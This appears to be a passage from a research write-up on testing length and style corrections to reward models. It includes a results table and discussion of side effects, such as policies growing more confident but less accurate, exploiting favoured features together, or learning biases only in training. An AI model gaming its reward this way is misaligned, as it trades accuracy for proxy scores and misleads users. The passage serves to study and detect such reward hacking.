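|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | Targeted feature | 310 → 270 | 290 → 240 |
| Answers with bold text | 3 points | 42% → 43% | 35% → 36% |
| Answers with a hedge | 3 points | 18% → 17% | 20% → 12% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 1 point | 61% → 64% | 60% → 57% |

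The correction succeeds with policy A. With policy B it leads to harmful substitution, because the answers became more confident and less accurate. Averaging accuracy across the two policies would hide this, since A's gain and B's loss cancel out.

The weaker corrections help explain why accuracy fell with policy B. If half the correction raised accuracy to 61%, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowered accuracy, the correction removed something useful. Varying the strength cannot show whether length matters in itself, for example because longer answers explain more, or only correlates with quality in policy B's answers, as f1 does for starting policy D in the first table.

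In the training runs, the rescaled reward shows how much of each change remains once the correction no longer alters the strength of optimisation.

Setting the acceptable changes in advance also avoids a problem with the default rule in Lamparth and colleagues, which counts a change as zero if it is within sampling noise. Under that rule, a developer is more likely to find no side effects with a small study than with a large one. Suppose bold text rises by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −4 to 6. The default rule counts this as zero. If the acceptable change is 3 points, the result is undecided because the interval includes larger changes, and the developer needs more data.

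### What the plan can miss

If a test finds no new bias, that means only that none of the measured features shifted. An automated search for biases can suggest more features to measure, but the developer still has to check whether an optimised policy uses them more. Best-of-n selection can also miss a bias that the policy learns to exploit only in training, because best-of-n chooses among answers that the starting policy already writes.

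Averages can hide a change in how features combine. Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, and half of the long answers and half of the short ones contain bold text. If optimisation put bold text in every long answer and removed it from every short one, the share of answers with bold text would still be 50%. Counting the answers with each combination of length and bold text would show whether the policy has learned to use the two favoured features together.

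RewardBench 2 already covers part of the plan. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it includes a test on tied answers, and its scoring reflects the size of reward differences as well as their order. The benchmark's developers also found that a high score may not carry over to reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, which supports testing more than one starting policy. But RewardBench 2 tests reward models on fixed answers, as RM-Bench does for style, so it cannot show whether a length correction made a policy more confident or more sycophantic.
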